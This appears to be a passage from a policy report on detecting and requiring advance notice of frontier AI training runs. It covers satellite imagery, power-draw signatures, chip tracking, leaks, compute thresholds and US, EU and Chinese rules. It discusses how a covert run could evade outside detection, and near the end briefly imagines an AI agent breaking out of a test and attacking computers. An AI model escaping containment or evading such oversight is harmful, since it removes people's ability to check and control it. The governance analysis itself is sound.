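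Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group finds and measures data centres. Its analysts start with company announcements, news reports and social media, which often give a rough location. They then search satellite images for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. A warehouse or factory may have one of these, but rarely all three. After a newspaper reported that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, the analysts found a large area of cleared land there and recognised the buildings on it because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

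The cooling equipment also gives an idea of a site's size. Chips turn electricity into heat, so the number and diameter of the fans outside indicate roughly how much power the hardware inside can draw. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a figure in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they at first mistook one type of cooling for another and arrived at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

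Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 2, that means a range of about 680 to 1,320 megawatts. These figures are for capacity, and a site may draw much less power on a given day.

Analysts can also date construction from a series of images, which show when builders clear the ground, finish the roofs and install the cooling units. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so analysts may know about a huge site a year or more before anyone trains a model there. But the images show only when a building is ready for use, not when a training run begins, because nothing on the roof changes at that point.

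Smaller sites are harder to identify. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that analysts use as a unit of computing power. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling equipment that would look out of place on an ordinary building of the same size, whereas a 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. The estimate rests mainly on one test of an automatic image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than those published.

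Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The database concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, most of them in the United States, and many countries publish few building permits. A government with its own satellites and a larger staff could probably find much more.

### Electricity and exhaust fumes

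Colossus 2 gets much of its electricity from gas turbines just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) measured the turbines' exhaust from orbit with a NASA air-pollution instrument. The study averaged the instrument's hourly readings over two-week periods and accounted for wind and for pollution from Memphis. It first detected a plume in December 2025, soon after the turbines started up, and measured rising emissions through August 2026.

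The detection depended on unusually dirty turbines. After February 2026, average emissions were about 19 times what the permit for the site's permanent turbines would allow. Gauld and colleagues could not have detected emissions at the permitted level, and a data centre that took its power from the grid would produce no plume of its own. Even at Colossus 2, the exhaust shows only that someone is generating electricity, and a two-week average is too coarse to show when a particular computing job started.

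Electricity meters measure a site's power use more directly. Unlike most offices and shops, data centres draw a lot of power at all hours, but so do refrigerated warehouses, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines, some with capacities of up to 500 megawatts. A government can usually obtain records from its own country's utilities and then ask what a large customer does. A foreign government would have to steal the records.

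An observer who knows that a building holds computers still cannot tell from their power use what they are being used for. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing. Power use is also a poor guide to whether AI chips are training a model or answering customers' questions, since both can keep thousands of chips busy.

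The rhythm of the power use is more informative. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that when Meta trained Llama 3.1, the site's power draw swung by tens of megawatts. Serving customers doesn't produce this regular pattern, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

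Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a site's power supply could pick up this rhythm. Their method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data when the meter took at least two readings a second and the operator did not try to hide the training. It raised a false alarm in 1% of the five-minute periods without a large run, so a site that was only serving customers would set off about three false alarms a day. An observer would therefore have to combine many periods before drawing a conclusion. Six months earlier, Ansari had complained that nobody had published error rates for this kind of detection.

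These rates come entirely from simulated data. Engineers' published measurements support the simulation of training, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the simulation of customer service and have not checked it against a real site. Their method detects a regular cycle of work, whatever causes it. A company that ran a model over a large batch of documents might produce a similar cycle without training anything.

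Even a perfect detector of training would leave the size of the run uncertain. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) finds that power measurements alone put only weak limits on how much computation took place. Someone also has to install a power meter on or near the site, which a foreign government could seldom do without permission. Such a meter therefore belongs with the checks that need a developer's help, unlike a satellite that can detect a missile launch on the other side of the world.

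### One run in a very large site

Suppose that a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, five times Belfield's estimate for GPT-4. A US executive order of 2023, which the next administration revoked, used the same figure as its threshold for reporting. The developer has 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and achieves 40% of that speed in practice:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

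10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The run draws about 140 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip including a share of the surrounding equipment. That is as much as a small city uses, but only 15% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest site in September 2026.

With current chips the share is much smaller. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the site's Nvidia B200 and B300 chips can do the work of 1.112 million H100s. Epoch AI rates an H100 at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 8-bit numbers, the format it believes most frontier training runs now use. If the developer again achieves 40% of the top speed, the whole site performs about 8.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second and could finish the run in 32 hours. Spread over 29 days, the run would use 4.5% of the site, or about 43 megawatts.

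Most of the fall from 140 to 43 megawatts comes from using shorter numbers. The first calculation used roughly the speed of an H100 with 16-bit numbers, and halving their length about doubles the speed. The rest comes from newer chips that do more work per unit of electricity.

| Training compute | Time with all of Colossus 2 | Share of the site for a 29-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Belfield's estimate for GPT-4) | 6 hours | 0.9% |
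| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32 hours | 4.5% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 13 days | 45% |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 131 days | About 4.5 sites of this size |

The table assumes that a developer could use the whole site as one machine, but Epoch AI notes that the buildings at a site may not be networked together. Still, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only a small part of the site and would be easy to overlook among its other work. Three companies use Colossus 2: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes programming tools. An outsider who noticed an extra 43 megawatts of power use could not tell which company was responsible, or whether that company had just gained more customers.

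The uncertainty about the site's power capacity is also several times larger than the power the run uses. If Colossus 2's true capacity were at the low end of Epoch AI's likely range, the estimate would be too high by about 270 megawatts, enough to power six such runs at once.

A site's capacity sets an upper limit on what its users can train. For Colossus 2 that limit is not much help, because the site could perform nearly 280 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, one after another. An observer who knew its capacity exactly would still not know whether its users had trained one large model, dozens of small ones or none.

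### Chip sales and company documents

Tracing who owns AI chips is another way to estimate who could train a frontier model. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, but would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, roughly ten times the 100,000 needed for the example run at the start of the calculation.

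*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends that governments track chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, so a government could track them from the time they are made. A developer can also spread one training run over several sites, which makes observing any single building less reliable.

Sales records show who has bought the hardware to train a large model, but the buyer may not be the user. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 1, a site in Memphis, while Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user. Companies often keep such rental agreements secret. Epoch AI says it sometimes doesn't know who uses a site, or what portion they use, even when it has measured the site perfectly.

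Company documents can fill some of these gaps. In the United States, a data centre with diesel generators usually needs an air-quality permit, and the application may list the generators, the number of planned buildings and the owner. Crusoe, which developed the Abilene site, published the site's power capacity and number of chips in a report on the company's social and environmental impact. Elon Musk has posted details of the Colossus sites on X. For Abilene, Epoch AI compared six sources, which gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building.

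These documents mostly describe construction plans, which often change. For example, Microsoft paused work on the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025. A building permit also need not mention a training run. When governments have asked about training compute, in the European Union's AI Act and the revoked US order, they have relied on developers' own figures. Ansari found that no jurisdiction had an independent technical way to check those figures or to confirm that developers had disclosed every run they should have.

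### Staff accounts and intelligence

An employee can reveal what satellite images can't show, such as which model a developer is training, when the work began and how much compute it will take. Quite a few people may know this. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, counted the contributors named in developers' papers and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The developers defined "contributor" differently, and the lists probably leave out many others who would notice a large project, such as suppliers and data-centre technicians.

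A frontier training run involves hundreds of people, so it is hard to keep entirely secret for months. But a leak depends on somebody deciding to talk. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective staff accounts are, because that depends on how many people know about a project and how loyal they are. They add that fewer people could know as AI systems take over more of AI development.

A voluntary code would give employees less reason to speak up than a ban would. Vladimir Pasechnik revealed a Soviet weapons programme that broke a treaty, whereas an engineer who reported an unannounced training run would be disclosing lawful work and breaking a confidentiality agreement. Most employees would not know whether their company had sent a notice. An engineer might mention the run to a friend or a reporter without realising that the government had never heard of it, and officials would have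 to work out for themselves that it was unannounced.

Intelligence agencies can search for this kind of information without waiting for someone to volunteer it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that they could use informants, intercepted communications and financial records of hiring or chip rentals, much as they have when looking for secret weapons programmes. Those searches have had mixed results. A 2004 British official review, which the paper cites, credited the agencies with penetrating the network through which the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology. It also cast doubt on a large share of the human sources behind Britain's reports about Iraqi weapons.

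Intelligence has another drawback as support for a code with many members. A government that learns of a run from an informant can seldom publish the evidence without risking the informant's exposure. Baker and colleagues point out that other countries would find such evidence hard to check. The United States has sometimes been reluctant to discuss the missile launches it detects, and would probably be more reluctant to reveal that it had a source inside a foreign AI company.

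### The case for outside observation

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources as supplements to stronger checks. They judge that each is either too limited to settle whether a state has complied, or possible to evade even when observers use it well. But they want verification that would work against a state determined to cheat on a binding agreement. A voluntary code might need much less, and outside observation has some strengths.

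The largest runs still need rare facilities. According to *The Closing Window*, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, and relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing capacity. Outsiders can list many of those data centres and name their owners. If a developer has no access to any of them, it is unlikely to be training one of the world's largest models in secret. This check is useful and easy to do, but it is less reliable when a state makes a serious effort to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities with the capacity of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think one at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

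A run also becomes easier to notice as it takes up more of a site. At 10²⁷ FLOP, the developer in the example would need almost half of Colossus 2 for a month. It would probably have to move other work elsewhere, rent more chips or turn customers away, and its suppliers and competitors might notice. At 10²⁸ FLOP, it would need the entire site for more than four months.

Runs will keep getting easier to notice only if they grow faster than the sites. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. If developers' biggest runs grow at the same rate, they will still need a large part of a conspicuous site. But a run of any fixed size will need a shrinking share of the largest site. At this pace, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would go from 4.5% of that site to about 1% in 14 months. The choice of compute threshold therefore also affects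 how much of the activity outsiders could see.

Outsiders' chance of detecting a site can be very different from their chance of detecting a run. They are almost certain to detect a site of several hundred megawatts in the United States. Their chance of detecting an unannounced run there is much harder to estimate, because it depends mainly on people talking, and nobody seems to have measured how often they do. If, for illustration, there were an independent 10% chance each month that someone revealed the run, a six-month project would have a 47% chance of discovery. Under the earlier model of when to give notice, a developer facing that chance would give notice if secrecy were worth less than about nine tenths of the loss from being found out. For a long-range missile, the threshold is 19 times the loss.

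### How a training run differs from a launch

A long-range missile leaves one place at one moment and flies for about half an hour. Very little else looks like its hot exhaust plume, so a government whose satellites detect the plume knows almost at once that something has happened that may have required notice.

Training a frontier model takes days to months, according to Kimpson and colleagues, and the building may look the same before, during and after. The closest equivalent to a missile's plume is a once-a-second fluctuation in the power supply, which an observer can measure only with equipment near the site.

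The length of a training run mainly helps observers who have human sources, because it gives employees weeks in which to talk. Satellites also get many chances to photograph the site, but repeated photographs of an unchanged roof add very little information.

A developer can also interrupt a run, which no one can do with a missile in flight. It saves copies of the partly trained model so that it can resume from the latest one after a fault, on other chips if necessary. It may train several small models before the main one, or start from a model it finished the year before. The starting date is therefore partly a matter of definition, and two honest engineers on the same project might give dates a month apart.

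Training notices would be harder to verify than launch notices, which are believable because outsiders can check them. If a training notice announced a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at Colossus 2 starting on 1 March, an outsider could confirm that the site existed and was large enough, but would need information from inside the company to find out whether the run began in March or used ten times more compute than announced.

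A missile test uses up the missile, whereas a training run produces a file that the developer can copy as often as it likes. The best openly available models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable disk. *The Closing Window* notes that a model that needed many thousands of chips to train can run on just a few, and that other states could not verify that its owner had deleted every copy.

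Late discovery therefore harms a developer less than it does in the earlier model. If outsiders discovered an unannounced run three months after it ended, the developer would still have the finished AI model and could have been using it internally since then.

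## Advance notice of AI training and release

An AI code would first have to specify which event requires notice. It could call for notice when a developer starts a training run, when the run crosses a compute threshold, when the developer's staff begin using the model, or when the developer releases it.

Suppose a developer starts a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP on 1 January and trains at a steady pace for 130 days. After about seven weeks of post-training, it lets its staff use the model from 1 July and puts it on sale on 1 November. The run passes 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the 2023 US order, after 13 days.

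| Event that prompts a notice | Date in the example | Time until release | What the recipient could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a new run | 1 January | 10 months | Further training of older models |
| Crossing 10²⁶ FLOP | 14 January | 9½ months | Capable models that need less compute |
| Internal use | 1 July | 4 months | Theft of the model during training |
| Release | 1 November | None, unless the code sets a period of advance notice | Months of internal use, and models that the developer never sells |

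An earlier notice gives testers more time but less information. In January even the developer can only guess what the model will be able to do, but by July the developer has test results.

### Choosing the event

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model. The next month it released R1, a version of V3 trained further to work through problems step by step. R1 was much better at mathematics and programming, and it alarmed American officials and investors. DeepSeek put the cost of chip time for V3 at about $5.6 million, and later put the further training for R1 at $294,000, about 5% as much. Under a code that covered only new pre-training runs, DeepSeek would have had to give notice of V3 but not of R1.

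A code could also cover further training, but developers do it constantly. If they sent a notice each time, recipients might soon stop reading the notices.

A compute threshold would prevent that, because most jobs fall below it. It would also have missed both of DeepSeek's models. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of one. V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

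6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European Union's, which is 10²⁵ FLOP.

This problem grows as training methods improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with a tenth of the compute after about 27 months. The paper's range for the halving time, roughly 5 to 14 months, would make the wait between 17 and 47 months. Predicting text is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but the compute needed is clearly falling. Belfield, who proposed several institutions based on compute, acknowledged that big improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for them.

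A fixed threshold also becomes too low as training budgets grow and more ordinary models exceed it. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP. A government could therefore receive dozens of notices about unremarkable models and none about a small, capable one.

Internal use is harder to define, but it may matter most, because a model can make progress on research problems before any customer can use it. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

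If OpenAI planned to wait more than a month before releasing the model, a rule requiring 30 days' notice of release would not yet have applied. With notice at the start of training, a government would have learned of the run months before anyone knew that the model could do research mathematics. Notice at the start of internal use would have come when the company had some idea of the model's abilities, but before the rest of the world had seen the results.

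Training teams try out unfinished versions of a model from early on, so a code would need to distinguish testing from use. It could define the start of use as the first day anyone outside the training and testing teams uses the model for ordinary work. It would also have to count use by automated systems inside the company, since a developer could set a model to work on AI research with few people involved, and outsiders could not see this happen.

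Governments can see when a model is released. If a company sends a notice on Monday and the model is on sale on Tuesday, the government that received it knows the notice was late. In this respect a release is the closest thing in AI to a missile launch. The term "release" still needs a definition, because a company may offer a model first to a few selected customers, then to paying subscribers and finally to everyone.

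A sensible code would probably require notice both at the start of internal use and before release. Once a model is on sale, a government could ask when the company's staff began using it and compare the answer with the first notice. This check would not work for models that are never sold. A training notice would add useful warning for the largest runs, especially if a government wanted to protect the model from theft, but a developer would have more to lose by giving it.

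### Rules based on training compute

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the main American attempt to require notice of AI training. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about any training above 10²⁶ FLOP that they were planning or carrying out, how they protected the resulting model from theft, and how it performed in safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president demand information from industry. In September 2024 the department proposed that companies report every quarter on any such training they planned for the next six months.

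President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had adopted that rule. The following month, xAI released Grok 3, the first model that analysts widely estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. xAI had probably done most of the training while the order was in force, but the public does not know whether it told the government. The order therefore offers almost no evidence on whether developers would give notice on time.

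Belfield, writing while the order was in force, hoped that developers would first announce their runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval in advance, which he compared to the approval regulators require for some rocket launches. He thought the burden would be small because only a few companies could train frontier models, and they did so once or twice a year. The revocation shows how easily such a plan can fail when it depends on an executive order, which the next president can cancel in a day.

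The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. They must do so without delay, and at most two weeks after the model crosses that threshold or they learn that it will. According to the Act's preamble, developers can know this before training ends because they allocate computing power in advance. A careful company might therefore give notice before the run begins, while another might wait until the run is well under way and argue that it has only just become sure.

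The duty has applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that ignore it up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duty covers companies that put a model on the European market, and the preamble excludes some models that a company uses only for internal processes. A developer that kept a model for its own research might therefore never have to give notice, however much compute it had used.

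These rules offer some support for the prediction that a code's scope would lag behind the technology. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, released that February, because it put more effort into post-training. Belfield had defined frontier systems as the largest yet trained, which would have excluded GPT-5, the better of the two models.

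Officials can update these rules more easily than diplomats can update the Hague Code. The European Commission can change the threshold unless the European Parliament or member governments object, and Biden's order required the Commerce Department to revise its technical conditions regularly. No single company could veto a change, whereas an AI code between governments would probably have to work by consensus.

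### Early access before release

Trump's own order on frontier models, signed on 2 June 2026, takes a different approach. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defence of government networks, decides which models the order covers, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a limited release to "trusted partners" that the developer selects with the government.

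The order creates no licensing requirement and no penalties. Levi and colleagues, of the law firm Skadden, warn that developers that don't take part might still find it harder to win government contracts or get early help with cybersecurity. That risk could give a company that sells to the government a stronger incentive than any diplomatic complaint gives a state in the Hague Code.

Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that gave the government one day would be within the limit, much as a state can satisfy the Code with an hour's notice of a launch. The unpublished framework that implements the order may set a minimum.

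Testing for hacking ability avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold, because a model that is good at hacking would qualify whatever its size. But the NSA cannot test a model and decide whether it is covered until it knows the model exists, so the scheme depends on the developer giving earlier, informal notice. Because the scheme considers only hacking, it might also miss a model that could speed up AI research or help someone make a biological weapon.

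The public has learned little about how the scheme works. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day, the White House showed the framework to staff from large technology companies. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that developers of open-source models were largely left out, and that groups from both left and right asked for the framework to be published.

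The White House had still not released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had access to it. It does not seem to have been published since. Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, though the order expressly rules out a mandatory one.

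Three people who knew the policy told Politico that it exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, add that such models were not yet as capable as the best American ones. That is a fair reason to give them lower priority. But once a company has published a model, it cannot get the copies back if a problem comes to light, so testers' findings could change the outcome only before release. A company that sells access to a model can still withdraw it or add safeguards later.

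The prediction that confidential filing would stop the public from judging who complies seems almost too mild for the American framework, because outsiders can read neither the notices nor the rules. The Hague Code's notices are also secret, but anyone can read the code and learn what its members promised. If one American developer gave full access for 30 days and another gave none, a customer would see only a new model on sale in both cases.

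Since August 2023, China has required companies to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if they offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, the regulator expects companies to register before launch. It publishes the names of registered services and had listed 346 by the end of March 2025.

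Outsiders can compare that list with the services on sale, a check that is not possible under the American framework. But the list does not show how a model performed in its assessment, much of which concerns political and other forbidden content. The rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China, so a Chinese developer could train a very capable model and use it for research without filing anything under them.

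### What developers announce by choice

If developers announce only what others would soon learn anyway, they should be willing to give notice of a release but reluctant to give notice of training. They were slow to cooperate even on releases. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute access to new models before release, although they had backed such testing at a summit the previous November. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, now tests frontier models before release, though companies still take part voluntarily. Levi and colleagues describe its role as more established than the American government's.

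Developers have been surprisingly willing to say that they are training new models. In May 2024, OpenAI mentioned in a post about a new safety committee that it had recently begun training its next frontier model. That July, Elon Musk announced on X that xAI had started training in Memphis with 100,000 H100 chips. Neither company had to disclose this. A company that is raising money or hiring engineers may gain more from publicity than it loses by giving up secrecy. This is the direct benefit, b, in the earlier model of when to give notice, and it was apparently large enough for both companies to do so.

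Anthropic went further in November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the start moved from November to January, and that Anthropic did not name the model or give a release date.

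This was in effect a fairly informative public training notice. Lotz quotes Amodei's remark that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap were three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of it, and competitors now knew they had this time. Anthropic's shares nevertheless rose by about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). One morning's share price is weak evidence of why they rose, but investors do not seem to have punished the disclosure.

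But Anthropic announced a delay, which made it look responsible. It does not seem to have told the public beforehand that it planned to start in November. If training begins in January or later, Anthropic's decision about whether to announce the start will be a better test, because an announcement would earn it less praise. Rojas also notes that smaller research projects continued during the delay and were expected to make up part of the lost time. A notice that covered only the main run would not have mentioned them.

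The prediction therefore needs changing. Developers announce what others would soon learn, and they also announce secrets when this helps them. But they do not provide a complete record, so a code would help mainly by making developers give notice when the news is dull or unwelcome.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation for companies at or near the frontier. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, according to Parekh. They would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. The aim is to slow a process in which AI systems improve their successors faster than people can check them.

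A waiting period would work only if developers gave notice. A regulator would have to know when training ended to count the days, and enough about the model to decide whether it was significantly more capable. The developer would supply this information, and someone with access to the company, such as the outside evaluators that a White House accord encouraged in September, would have to confirm it.

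Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait as an experiment. During that time, its staff may use a new model for safety and security work but not for research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait four to six times as long. A company that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up, so the difference may show roughly how much a developer will do without a law that binds its competitors.

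As Rojas notes, the essay also discloses that Anthropic had limited internal use of one frontier model until it had done more testing. This weakens the objection that internal use is too vague to trigger a notice. At least one developer already decides, model by model, how widely its staff may use a new system, and it could report the date of that decision on a form.

### A draft training notice

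The Code's launch notice has seven fields, and an AI notice could be about as short. The following draft is for an imagined developer planning a large training run in early 2027.

| Field | Example | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | A random code | Nothing, whereas numbers in sequence would show how many notices the developer had sent |
| Developer and contact | Company name and an office that answers at any hour | Very little |
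| Event | Pre-training of a new model | Whether to expect a new generation or an improved version of the last one |
| Start | First quarter of 2027 | When a competing model might appear |
| Training compute | 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP | The rough size of the developer's budget and ambitions |
| Location | United States, two sites | Where to look for more information |
| Earlier model used | None, or the reference of a previous notice | How much the developer relies on further training |
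| Use before release | Programming and AI research, from about July | How soon the model could speed up the developer's own work |
| Access for testers | From July | The likely time of release |

Anthropic's announcement gave roughly the third and fourth of these entries, along with its own name.

The draft leaves out the model's design, training data and methods. Competitors would most like to know these, and a government does not need them to decide when to hire testers or reserve computers. The developer can also give several entries as ranges, and the notice will still be useful. Runs of 2 × 10²⁷ and 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, for example, would go in the same compute band. The quarter in which training starts is precise enough for an office that needs months to prepare.

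The entry on use before release is harder to make vague without making it useless. An answer of "internal purposes" would fully protect the developer but give the recipient no useful information. If the developer says it will use the model for AI research, a rival learns that the developer's progress may soon accelerate. But a government worried about automated research most needs to know about that planned use.

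Dates would slip, as Anthropic's did. A launch notice under the 1988 agreement stays valid for four days, but a training notice would need to stay valid for a quarter. The developer would have to send another notice if it cancelled the run or postponed it beyond that period. Without such a rule, a recipient would soon be unable to tell which of the announced runs had happened.

Who receives the notice matters as much as what it contains. Let v again be the value of secrecy, L the loss if outsiders discover an unannounced run, and p the chance that they discover it. Now add q, the chance that the contents of a notice reach the developer's rivals. If discovery by outsiders ends the secrecy whether or not the developer gave notice, then giving notice is at least as good as silence when

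p ≥ qv / (qv + L)

Suppose that secrecy is worth ten times the loss from discovery. The values of q below are invented.

| Recipient of the notice | q | Detection probability at which notice pays |
|---|---|---|
| The public | 1 | 0.91 |
| Many governments, including rivals | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| One government that protects the notice well | 0.05 | 0.33 |

A developer might therefore accept confidential notice to its own government even when outsiders would probably not discover the run. It would let foreign governments read the same notice only if discovery were much more likely or the penalty much larger. Secrecy makes developers willing to give notice, but it also stops the public from judging whether they comply. A code could reduce this conflict by publishing a few harmless facts after the model goes on sale, such as who had sent a notice in the past year.

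### Notice between governments

All the American, European and Chinese arrangements carry information from a company to a public authority, whereas the Hague Code works between states.

The European rule also requires American developers that sell in Europe to notify the Commission, which can therefore have a legal right to learn of a large American model. No federal rule has given the US government an equivalent right since Biden's order ended, though California has its own law on frontier developers, which relies mainly on regular reports. The EU can require notice because it controls access to a large market, so it cannot require it from companies that do not sell there.

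Early access for one government could reduce the access others receive. One open question Conner lists about the American framework is whether it prevents companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, British testers might lose some of the access they now have.

The United States and China have come closest to discussing AI notices between states. Their first official talks, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. Carnegie argues that Washington should again refuse to trade chips for safety promises. Russia's conduct also supports keeping safety agreements separate from wider bargains, because it kept the narrow 1988 agreement on launch notices after abandoning a broader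 treaty.

Trump and Xi Jinping returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026. Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep AI models away from non-state groups (Brookings, 2026), and the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

By September the talks had moved on to a proposal for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the proposal and lists mistrust and competition among the obstacles. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the two leaders ended their summit in Washington that month without a formal agreement on AI.

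The U.S. and Chinese governments issued matching statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese statement uses "AI" in both places. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the dialogue was to meet by November. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

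Neither statement mentions notice of training or release. An incident channel might carry a warning that an AI agent had broken out of a test and was attacking computers in the other country, but it would not carry notice that a company was about to train a larger model, because nothing would have gone wrong.

Agreements to report incidents have led to advance notice before. In the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. The agreement also required them to announce some missile launches in advance, and in 1988 they extended this requirement to all long-range launches. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends leaving room to widen the scope of a channel for AI incidents in the same way. It also recommends placing the channel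 in civilian agencies, because military contacts are more likely to break off when relations worsen.

A message about a dangerous model could get no further than the civilian office that received it, much as Norway's 1995 rocket notice got no further than the office it reached. The civilian office would therefore need a direct line to testers and security specialists.

Governments would find it hard to disguise whose training runs they were announcing. The United States could try to protect its companies by reporting only that a developer on its territory would begin a run of a certain size in the next quarter, but there are so few frontier developers that a reader in Beijing could often guess which one. American companies would also have to trust the Chinese government not to pass the information to their Chinese competitors, and Chinese companies would have the same worry about the US government.

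Notice of releases would be easier to start with, because a leak so close to the release date would do the developer little harm. The other government could also use the warning. If a model is unusually good at finding software flaws, a country told three weeks early can repair some of its most important systems before criminals get access to the model.

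## Regular reports by AI developers

Hague Code members file a declaration each year even if they launch nothing. Dozens of AI companies now publish similar regular reports on how they manage the risks of their models. These reports contain little about individual training runs, but they offer direct evidence on three of the earlier predictions: who joins a voluntary scheme, whether one party's failure to report leads others to stop, and whether simpler forms produce better information.

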